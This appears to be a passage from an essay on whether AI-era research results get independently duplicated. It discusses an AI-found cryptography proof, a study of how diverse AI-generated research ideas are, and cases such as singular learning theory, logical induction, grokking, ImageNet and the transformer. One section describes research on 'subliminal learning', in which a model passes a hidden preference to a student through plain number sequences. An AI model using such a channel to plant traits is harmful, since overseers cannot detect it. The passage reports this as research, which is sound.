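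The scheme itself also had a source in the literature. Just before posting the paper, Ananth remembered seeing a very similar scheme, which Anne Broadbent of the University of Ottawa and several collaborators had published earlier that year with a much smaller set of keys. The groups have since merged their papers, and the joint version, *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai, 2026), explains that the smaller set can't provide such strong security. The AI model's contribution was therefore to enlarge the set and find the proof.

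A shared source can be hard to spot. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, the mathematician Bloom complains that AI-generated proofs often use strategies from the literature without citing them. Two papers with such proofs could draw on the same source without either citing it.

More overlaps soon followed. Ananth and colleagues describe a paper by Botteron, Designolle and Fawzi, on a family of schemes that includes their own, as concurrent and independent. In August, Behera, Cakan and Goyal proved a limit on two separated attackers who receive the same random challenge (*Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement for Coset States and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography*, 2026). They list two other new papers, on related limits for different quantum states, as concurrent.

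### How often do AI-generated ideas repeat?

People supplied the question in the cryptography case, but *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) let AI agents choose their own. The study gave agents built on six language models the research literature up to the end of 2025 and collected more than 90,000 proposals in four areas, including code generation and machine learning systems. It compared the proposals with each other and with papers people published in 2026. Another language model judged whether two documents shared a problem, a motivation, an approach or a research plan, and rarer matches counted for more.

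A set of documents scored higher on diversity when fewer of these elements also appeared in similar documents in the set. The human papers scored 84–88%. When the agents had only a description of the area, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 13–19% and K2 Horizon 38–66%. Giving each agent its own topic raised K2 Horizon's score to 77–83%, but no set of proposals reached the human level. The real gap is probably larger, because the sets of human papers were several times larger than the sets of proposals, so each paper had more chances of a match.

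Different models also tend to produce similar ideas, according to earlier studies that Zhong and colleagues cite, including one by Wenger and Kenett (2025). Two groups that use different companies' models may therefore be less independent than they seem.

However, the proposals rarely resembled what people later published. On average, they matched the ideas in the 2026 papers only 18% as well as those papers matched each other. The table shows the range across the four areas, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as an example of an AI model choosing its own topics.

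| Element of a 2026 paper | Also in another 2026 paper | Also in a DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | 19–28% | 0.9–3.0% |
| Motivation | 29–43% | 1.1–3.4% |
| Approach | 4–7% | 0–0.3% |
| Research plan | 3–7% | 0–0.1% |

The middle column is also a rough guide to duplication among human researchers. Many papers share a problem with another paper from the same year, but far fewer share an approach. Even the 4–7% probably overstates the number of published duplicates, since some matches will be follow-ups or papers by the same team, though it excludes unpublished ones. So in the rate model, $N$ shouldn't include every group working on a problem, because most of them may be heading for a different solution.

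These results don't conflict with the cryptography case, where the question was precise and the AI model could keep trying until it had a proof. The agents in *IdeaTaste*, however, had to choose a problem and describe a plan without running any experiments. They also used small or open models, not the strongest available.

Reviewers who didn't know which documents came from AI rated how likely each idea was to succeed. AI proposals that matched a 2026 paper averaged 54 out of 100, and those that matched none averaged 47, so an AI-generated idea may lack a duplicate because it isn't very good. Human papers, by contrast, averaged 69 if they matched an AI proposal and 72 if they didn't.

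### What a second discoverer may not replace

The rate model measures only delay and treats every version of a result as equally useful. It therefore leaves out anything that *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders, added to the basic finding. Cunningham's group had posted that finding 19 days earlier, so the field would have had it just as soon without Anthropic.

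Yet Neel Nanda, whose research the Anthropic paper influenced, later gave it much of the credit for making sparse autoencoders one of the most important developments in the field. He cited its rigorous early evidence that the method worked, its practical training advice, and useful concepts such as feature splitting, in which one feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger one.

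This is one researcher's judgement, and it can't show what would have happened without the paper. Cunningham's group or someone else might have supplied the same evidence and advice a few months later. Influence can also be harmful. Nanda had reservations about the method, and he set out to cover its biggest problems in *Sparse Autoencoders* (Nanda, 2024), a talk about the evidence for it. If Cammarata is right that researchers gave up on neurons too early, the paper's influence was partly harmful.

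Influence also depends on who publishes. Hill and Stein found that when a high-reputation laboratory scooped a little-known one, it received 66% of the two papers' combined citations. When the little-known laboratory published first, it received 47%. The papers in each race reported nearly the same discovery, so reputation probably explains much of the difference. A lesser-known group might therefore have made the same finding as Anthropic without attracting as many people to the subject.

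A duplicate can also add something the original lacked. The merged cryptography paper includes both groups' proofs of the lemma. The agreement between the proofs is weaker confirmation than usual, because the same AI model found both and could have made the same mistake twice. The code that Ananth and colleagues released for Lean, a program that verifies proofs step by step, is a better check. It covers the scheme's correctness and security but not its efficiency. Other researchers can also use it to check their own schemes.

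Sometimes the later group is more open. Other researchers could learn much more from DeepSeek's account of R1 than from what OpenAI had published about o1.

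## Which contributions have no known duplicate?

In 2024 the alignment researcher John Wentworth asked users of the forum LessWrong for discoveries that nobody else had been close to making. Wentworth argued that researchers who want their work to matter should learn from such cases, because someone else would soon have made the duplicated discoveries anyway. One of Wentworth's examples was Claude Shannon's information theory.

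One reply objected that a singleton is hard to verify unless the field ignored it for a long time, as biologists ignored Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance. Even then, being early may not have made much difference, since biologists started using Mendel's laws only after several scientists rediscovered them decades later.

The discussion suggests three tests. *Waiting time* is how long the necessary tools existed before anyone found the result. *Testimony* is what the discoverers' peers say about how close they themselves came to the result, although peers may be too polite and can't know what their own students would have found a year later. *Near misses* are results that are almost duplicates. Waiting time is probably the most useful test, because results that several people are pursuing can easily look like singletons but seldom stay undiscovered for decades.

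### Singular learning theory

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe began developing singular learning theory in the late 1990s. It describes Bayesian learning, in which a learner assigns a probability to every setting of a model's weights and updates these probabilities as data arrive. Textbook theory assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and curves upwards from it in every direction. Watanabe (2024) points out in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* that deep networks don't meet this condition, because the loss near a trained network's weights is flat in many directions.

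The theory's central quantity is the learning coefficient $\lambda$, also called the real log canonical threshold. Let $K(w)$ be how far the loss at weights $w$ lies above its minimum. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, explains that as $t$ shrinks to zero, the volume of weights with $K(w) < t$ is proportional to

$$t^{\lambda} (-\log t)^{m-1}$$

where $m$ is a whole number. A textbook model with $d$ weights has $\lambda = d/2$ and $m = 1$. Here are two models with two weights, each between −1 and 1:

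| $K(w)$ | $\lambda$ | $m$ | Area with $K < 0.0001$ | Area with $K < 0.000001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | 1 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.000003 |
| $w_1^2 w_2^2$ | 1/2 | 2 | 0.224 | 0.032 |

The second model's loss is lowest wherever either weight is zero, so its best settings form two lines that cross. The learning coefficient can measure how broad the minimum is even at the crossing, where every second derivative of the loss is zero and the usual measure, based on curvature, fails.

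It matters because it determines which solutions a Bayesian learner prefers. With $n$ examples and a loss of $L$ per example at the best weights, the cost of a solution (lower is better) is roughly

$$F_n \approx nL + \lambda \log n - (m-1) \log \log n$$

Suppose a crude solution has $\lambda = 1$, an exact solution has $\lambda = 5$, and both have $m = 1$. If the crude solution's loss is 0.01 higher, the learner selects the crude solution until the learner has seen about 3,200 examples, and then selects the exact one.

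Singular learning theory had a long waiting time. Its main tool is a theorem about singular points that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964, and other mathematicians had applied it to related problems by the mid-1970s. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who took up the theory about two decades after it began, said in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (Filan, 2024) that, as far as he knew, only Watanabe and his collaborators had really studied how Bayesian learning proceeds in singular models.

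Several groups had parts of Watanabe's result, but none of their work amounts to his theorems. Vladimir Arnold's school in Moscow had worked out how integrals of this kind behave near singular points, but only for fixed functions. In statistics the loss depends on random data, so Watanabe also had to show that the randomness stays under control near those points. Shun'ichi Amari and Kenji Fukumizu studied how singular points slow down training. Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that networks generalise better from flat minima, which is a looser version of the same intuition. *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (2017) takes the coefficient from Watanabe and uses it to measure a model's effective complexity, so it is a follow-up.

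The theory has no known duplicate, most likely because it required knowledge of advanced algebraic geometry and an interest in statistics, and very few people had both.

Researchers on the Alignment Forum disagree about how much singular learning theory adds. Skalse (2023) argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that it doesn't explain why neural networks generalise to examples they weren't trained on. A network with 500,000 weights can generalise well from 50,000 images of digits, but a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points probably wouldn't. Redundant weights can't be the whole explanation, because such networks can often fit random labels too. Skalse concludes that networks must favour simple functions for some further reason.

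In the replies to Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, a defender of the theory argued that it comes close to explaining how a model with more weights than data can generalise at all, but is far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on real data. Skalse agreed, and the defender conceded that some introductions to the theory could mislead readers on this point. The defender saw more value in the theory's account of sudden changes during learning.

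Another critic warns in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that the formulas are exact only with unlimited data, and that the errors could be enormous for large networks with realistic amounts of data. These objections concern the theory's usefulness, not whether another group also proved the theorems.

### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory can't represent uncertainty about mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gave a computable way to assign sensible probabilities to such claims before anyone has proved them.

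"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. Each day a slow program proves more theorems, and traders buy and sell shares at the current prices. A trader *exploits* the market if, across all assignments of true and false consistent with what the program has proved so far, its possible losses stay bounded while its possible gains grow without limit. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can exploit the market.

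This condition has many consequences. For example, suppose the price of a claim that nobody can ever refute fell towards zero. A trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents and so on. It would never spend more than $1 in total but could own as many shares as it liked, each of which might still pay $1. That would be exploitation, so a logical inductor's price for such a claim can't fall to zero. Garrabrant and colleagues designed the method to be computable and hard to exploit, and proved that ten other properties from the earlier literature follow.

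In 1950, the statistician I. J. Good described the problem that logical induction addresses, and the mathematics needed to solve it had existed for decades when the solution appeared in 2016. The person who nominated logical induction in the discussion Wentworth started judged that nobody else had been close. But the same reply mentioned earlier work by Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk, who helped develop a method that comes close to logical induction without duplicating it.

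Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive forecasting*, considered a forecaster who announces a probability $p$ for an event, and a sceptic who bets against the forecast. Before the forecast, the sceptic must announce how many tickets $S(p)$ to buy at each possible $p$, and $S$ must be continuous, with no sudden jumps. A ticket costs $p$ and pays 1 if the event happens. With $y = 1$ if it happens and $y = 0$ otherwise, the sceptic gains

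$$S(p)\,(y - p)$$

If $S$ is positive at some prices and negative at others, it must be zero somewhere in between, and the forecaster announces that price. For example, if the sceptic would buy $3 - 5p$ tickets, the forecaster announces 0.6 and the sceptic buys none. The forecaster says 1 if $S$ is always positive and 0 if it is always negative. The sceptic never makes money, and the forecaster needs no knowledge of the world. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) compares the strategy to bookkeeping that corrects past errors.

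Logical induction uses the same central step. For any trader, one can find prices at which it won't trade. But in the 2005 game the event is settled after every round, whereas a proof may take any length of time or never arrive. Garrabrant and colleagues also had to price an endless supply of related claims, and to combine infinitely many traders into one without letting any of them bet more than it could afford to lose. A competent reader of the 2005 paper would have needed several further ideas to reach logical induction, so it still counts as a singleton, though it was less isolated than the reply suggests.

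Not many people seem to have been looking for it. Two other attempts from 2016 came from the same small organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Inductive Coherence* (2016), by an overlapping team, adapted an older algorithm so that its probabilities would respect some logical relationships earlier. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) used complexity theory to define the best quick estimate of an answer that would take too long to compute. These attempts suggest the problem was also difficult, since people working on it full time tried several other approaches.

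### Grokking and subliminal learning

Some experimental findings also seem to have no duplicate, although the experiments took little compute. Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI described one in *Grokking* (2022), after presenting it at a workshop in 2021. They trained a small transformer on half the entries in a table of division modulo 97, which uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 96. The network memorised nearly all of these entries within 1,000 training steps. On the other half, it showed little sign of having learned a rule until about 100,000 steps, and became nearly perfect only after almost a million.

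Luck played a large part. According to *MIT Technology Review*, two of the researchers accidentally left some experiments running for days instead of hours. Researchers normally stop training when results on held-out examples stop improving, and doing so here would have hidden the effect.

Grokking was reported long after the experiment became feasible. In 2023 Andrey Gromov showed that a network with one hidden layer and plain gradient descent can also grok modular arithmetic, so an ordinary computer of the early 2000s could probably have run a version of the experiment. Two earlier results were partial precedents. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2017 that some simple classifiers keep changing in useful ways long after they fit all their training data, and Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found in 2019 that a network's test error can fall, rise and then fall again during training.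 Neither group reported a network that went from near-total failure to near-perfect generalisation so long after memorising its training data.

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a language model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After removing anything that wasn't a number, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on these sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different starting weights.

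A short calculation shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change $\delta$. The student starts from the shared weights and takes one gradient step towards matching the teacher's outputs on some inputs $x$. If $J_x$ is the table of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, then for squared error the student's step is proportional to $\sum_x J_x^\top J_x \delta$, and

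$$\delta \cdot \sum_x J_x^\top J_x \, \delta = \sum_x \| J_x \delta \|^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher overall, whatever the inputs are about. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this. They also trained a student network to imitate a digit-reading teacher on images of random noise, matching only extra outputs that had nothing to do with digits. The student could then recognise more than half of a set of real handwritten digits.

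That last experiment would have been easy by 2015, when Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean popularised training one network on another's outputs. They came fairly close themselves when one of their student networks learned to recognise most handwritten threes without ever seeing one, because the teacher's probabilities for other digits carried information about threes. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images that looked wrongly labelled to people, and the networks still did well on correctly labelled ones. In both cases the training data contained relevant information, even if people couldn't see it, whereas in subliminal learning the data are informative only for a model with the same starting weights as the teacher.

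"Subliminal Learning" showed that a language model can pick up a preference for owls by training on number sequences generated by a model that has it. Few people would have thought to check this. Several of the researchers had also worked on emergent misalignment, another surprising result that took few resources to produce. Two such findings from one group suggest that it is good at choosing unusual questions rather than only lucky.

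### ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues introduced in 2009. It grew to about 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories. In 2012 a neural network won the annual contest based on it with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Most computer vision researchers soon switched to neural networks.

The team took its categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, and found candidate pictures with search engines. People then had to check the pictures. Li first considered paying students, but estimated that this would take 90 years. The team instead hired nearly 50,000 workers in 167 countries through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks that had opened in 2005. The waiting time was therefore only a few years.

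ImageNet had a close rival in Tiny Images, which Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and William Freeman published in 2008. Both projects set out to collect pictures of everything, and both took their nouns from WordNet and their pictures from search engines. Tiny Images had almost 80 million pictures for about 75,000 nouns, but each picture was only 32 by 32 pixels. Nobody checked its labels, while ImageNet paid people to check its own.

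We can infer little from the lack of a later duplicate, because nobody has a reason to rebuild a dataset they can download. Without ImageNet, someone would probably have built a substitute. By 2015 Google had an internal set of 100 million labelled images. But a private collection might not have helped outsiders such as the university team that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. Cost and other researchers' doubts that so much labelling was worthwhile explain ImageNet's uniqueness better than the difficulty of the idea does.

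### Was the transformer a singleton?

The transformer has the weakest claim of these candidates, although it had the most influence. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced it in June 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. Other groups had recently published most of its parts:

| Part | Earlier version |
|---|---|
| Attention to the words of an input text | Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014 |
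| Shortcuts that carry activations past each layer | He and colleagues, 2015 |
| Attention between words of the same text | Cheng, Dong and Lapata, 2016 |
| Separate keys and values | Miller and colleagues, 2016 |
| Rescaling each token's activations to a standard range | Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016 |
| Several attention patterns in parallel | Lin and colleagues, 2017 |

Most earlier translation models were recurrent, meaning they processed a text one word at a time. The transformer used only attention to move information between words, so it could process all the words of a training text at once.

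Facebook researchers came close to the transformer in May 2017, when Jonas Gehring and colleagues posted a translation model that also had no recurrence and processed words in parallel. It used attention between the two languages, but within each text it used convolution, which combines a few neighbouring words at a time. To get to the transformer, they would have had to replace the convolutions with attention, and that change helped a good deal. On a standard English–German test, Facebook's model scored 25.2 (higher is better), and the smaller transformer scored 27.3 with about a third of the training computation.

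In September 2017 Tao Shen and colleagues posted a sentence-reading network that, like the transformer, used attention without recurrence or convolution. They knew of Google's paper before they published, since they compared their version of attention with the transformer's. Schmidhuber's 1991 fast weight system was the precursor of linear attention but lacked most of the transformer's other parts.

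No other group is known to have put together the whole design independently. But its parts were recent, several strong laboratories were working on faster translation, and one of them may have needed to replace only one component to arrive at the same design. Someone else would probably have built something similar within a year or two, though perhaps not as simple.

### Did the singletons matter at the time?

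Some singletons may have no duplicate because they weren't worth much, so nobody else looked for them. Logical induction is the most open to this criticism. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't meant for practical use, and most of its guarantees apply only in the long run. A critic quoted in *Some criticisms of the logical induction paper* compares the algorithm to an author who writes out every possible string of characters in some arbitrary order. The reply there is that efficient versions may exist for large classes of natural problems, but nobody knows them yet.

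Grokking mattered little to product developers in 2021 because they had no use for a network that does arithmetic modulo 97. It later became useful as a small, repeatable example of a network changing how it solves a problem. ImageNet is the clearest counterexample to the criticism that work goes unduplicated because it is unimportant. It proved extremely valuable, and rivals passed it over because they misjudged it. A result may therefore go unduplicated because it only seemed unimportant.

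Singular learning theory resembles Mendel's laws in that most of the field ignored it for years. Watanabe's head start probably saved the theory's later users years of work, because they took over a finished body of theorems instead of deriving it themselves. They are still extending it. *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (Drton, Gross and colleagues, 2025) derives exact learning coefficients for a widely used family of statistical models, and *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) develops a version of the theory for finite amounts of data.
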